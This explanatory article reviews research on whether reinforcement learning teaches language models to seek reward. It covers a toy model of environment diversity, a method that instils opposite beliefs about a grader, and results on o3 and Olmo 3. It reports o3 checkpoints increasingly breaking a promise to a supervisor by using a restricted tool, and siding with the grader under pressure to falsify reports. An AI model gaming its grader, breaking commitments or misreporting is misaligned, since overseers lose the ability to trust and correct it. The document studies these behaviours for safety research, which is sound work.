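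Findings about a recent model give the second premise some support. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, which found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easy to exploit from those that are not. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had helped it earn reward.

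### How many environments it takes

A simplified case shows why the number of environments can matter so much. Suppose a model starts out seeking reward in 0.1 per cent of its attempts, and these attempts earn 0.2 points more than the rest. In each environment, the model's skill at the local tasks catches up after 100 updates, and seeking reward no longer gives an advantage. When the model moves to a new environment, it keeps all of its tendency to seek reward but none of the skill specific to the old one.

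We assume that each update before that point raises the log-odds of reward-seeking, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $0.5\times0.2\times p(1-p)$. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the first steps tiny, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. While $p$ is small, each update lowers $1/p$ by about 0.1. Since $1/p$ starts at 1,000, reward-seeking becomes common after roughly 10,000 updates, or about 100 environments. Solving the equation more exactly gives the following thresholds.

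| Initial share of reward-seeking attempts | Environments needed for it to exceed half |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 102 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,002 |

*Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity. In the post's simulations, as in the table, rarer tendencies needed more environments, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern held when the simulated environments differed and skills transferred better between similar ones.

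Reward-seeking rises abruptly near the threshold. From an initial share of 1 in 1,000 attempts, it reaches 10 per cent with 100 environments and 82 per cent with 102. Adding environments can have this effect without increasing the total amount of training. If the model spends the same 10,200 updates on only ten environments, the share ends at 0.11 per cent, because reward-seeking has an advantage only during the first 100 updates in each.

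In this example, nothing lowers the share of reward-seeking once its advantage has gone. A KL penalty towards the starting model would bring it back down to 0.1 per cent, because the penalty preserves the original proportions of actions with equal rewards. A penalty on long reasoning might also discourage reward-seeking, since thinking about a grader takes extra words. The post sets such length penalties aside when it assumes that reward-seeking is always rewarded.

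### Objections to the premises

One reader of the post objected that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably transfers well too. Another agreed and guessed that most abstract reasoning skills do. This weakens the third premise. Yang and colleagues' puzzle generators, for example, improved models' scores on outside benchmarks. If local skill transferred completely in the worked example, it would catch up after 100 updates in total, however many environments there were, and reward-seeking would stay near 0.1 per cent. The argument therefore requires reasoning about the grader to transfer better than the skills the designers want, and nobody has shown that it does in general.

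Another objection is that reward-seeking may depend on local skill. Knowing which tests a grader will run doesn't help a model that cannot write the program. If reward-seeking adds nothing beyond local skill, a model would do better to improve that skill than to do the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. But the reader who raised this objection also noted that reward-seeking could prevail if it transferred so well that it was a more efficient way to reach the same performance.

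The model in *Physics of RL* treats the two skills as independent, which the post describes as probably unrealistic. The post suggests letting reward-seeking attempts benefit from local skill too, which would make reward-seeking more likely to win because its advantage would last longer. The argument can therefore hold even if reward-seeking depends on local skill. It depends more on whether thinking about the grader still helps once a model can do the task. This probably helps little if the grader is an exact check of the finished work, and more if the grader has gaps or particular preferences.

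A model's starting point also matters. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes how the strategies a model tries first can determine which one it ends up with. On this account, if developers made reward-seeking rarer before reinforcement learning, it would take more environments to bring it out.

*Physics of RL* proposes to test the argument on language models whose skills researchers can set in advance. They would choose environments where reasoning about the grader helps, fine-tune the model to reason this way often enough for training to reinforce it, and measure how much of each skill transfers. They would then vary the number of training environments. If the argument is right, training on more environments should reinforce this reasoning even when the model starts out using it less often.

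### Trait selection decomposition

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a more general account that covers traits other than reward-seeking. The work came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and also involved researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The aim is to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

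Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying the decomposition on real models and in more than one kind of reinforcement learning set-up. However, a formula can correctly account for changes in a trait during one training run without predicting which trait will dominate when the environments change. That also depends on how much reward each trait brings and how well it transfers, which researchers have to measure for the specific models and environments.

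### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

A reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They did not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted.

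Their method has three steps:

1. Another language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world. In this world, the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite.
2. One copy of the model under study trains on these documents. A second copy trains on documents in which the preferences are swapped.
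3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses the style.

Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so that the copies could not simply imitate other models.

Let $r_1$ be the share of answers that use a given style in the copy that believes the grader wants it and the other party does not. Let $r_2$ be the share in the copy with the opposite beliefs. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by

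$$\Delta=\log\frac{r_1}{1-r_1}-\log\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}.$$

Each term is the log-odds that one copy uses the style. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader.

The opposing party is necessary because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law. In a test with only one party, this would have looked like obedience to the law.

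Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, shifted much less. This matched Redwood's view that the Kimi model had taken up cheating less strongly.

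### The drift towards the grader in o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The tests used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints. The average preference changed comparatively little when the choice was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The drift was therefore specific to the grader, although its strength varied between tasks.

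Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The researchers gave one copy of the model the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and gave the other copy the reverse. They ran each copy about 300 times.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty (%) | $\Delta$ |
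|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. The model's sensitivity to the belief grew in the same way in a second test, where it is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

Documents about a grader that rewards finishing tasks changed the late checkpoint's behaviour little. Nearly all the change came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. This may be because the late checkpoint already expected its grader to reward finished tasks. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because both sets drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

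Models' written reasoning is a poor substitute for this measure. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would miss some of the behaviour and would see little sign of the growth in the honesty test.

These measurements are good evidence that the late checkpoint acted on its beliefs about the grader. But they come from one training run of an old model, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Some difference between the documents could also favour one party for reasons unrelated to those beliefs.

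### A failed replication on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji described trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 during a course in AI safety research, but the effect did not replicate. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check.

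Both studies used synthetic documents to instil opposite beliefs, then tested whether further reinforcement learning made a model more likely to side with its grader. But the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, whereas Olmo had been trained on example answers and on preferences between answers before RLVR began. OpenAI probably also did much more reinforcement learning on o3. Either difference could explain the results. The Olmo models may also not have absorbed the claims in the documents. Højmark and colleagues had this problem too, since their models seldom recalled the instilled claims in some environments.

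The Olmo result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces a reward-seeker. It is easier to check than the o3 result because the code, documents and trained models are public. But it is a single attempt on one family of models, so it is weak evidence that the o3 effect is unusual.

RLVR did make Olmo more likely to remark that someone might be testing it. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found that the rate of such remarks was about 1 per cent during the initial training on text. It rose when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply when it learned from preferences, and rose again during RLVR. A model can apparently become more aware of tests without becoming more inclined to side with its grader.

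Bharadwaj and Kirk also cite a comparison between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, in which such remarks roughly doubled after about three more weeks of RLVR on the same data, so the increase did not require more variety. The drift in o3 might likewise have come from longer training or greater ability. Neither the o3 study nor the Olmo replication varied the number of environments, so neither tests the claim that variety teaches reward-seeking. A direct test would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, using the same amount of compute for each, and then measure $\Delta$ for each copy.

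### Whether good behaviour also transfers

If reasoning about graders can spread from one environment to another, so might honesty or concern for users. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about AI systems that behaved well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

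Training directly on cases like the test was less successful. It improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits, as one would expect if the model had learned what to do in one recognisable kind of situation. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes the underlying distinction as one between training a model's actions and training its motivations, and warns that developers cannot yet predict well what happens when they try to change its motivations.

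Reinforcement learning can also teach good traits that transfer. OpenAI researchers trained models on realistic scenarios that targeted traits such as truthfulness, and the models improved on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own scenarios on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, using 100 training steps with 512 answers in each. The model improved in areas it had not trained on, did better on alignment benchmarks, and became harder to corrupt with prompts that told it to play a harmful character. The same training had much weaker effects on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their scenarios were not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

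Such successes may not be typical. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The argument from transfer does not rule out training that spreads good traits instead of reward-seeking, but developers cannot rely on adding more scenarios to achieve this.

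A better score on an unfamiliar alignment test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a reward-seeker that detects it is being graded on honesty would also score better. Measuring $\Delta$ before and after alignment training would help show whether the model had become more honest or only better at detecting when honesty is rewarded.
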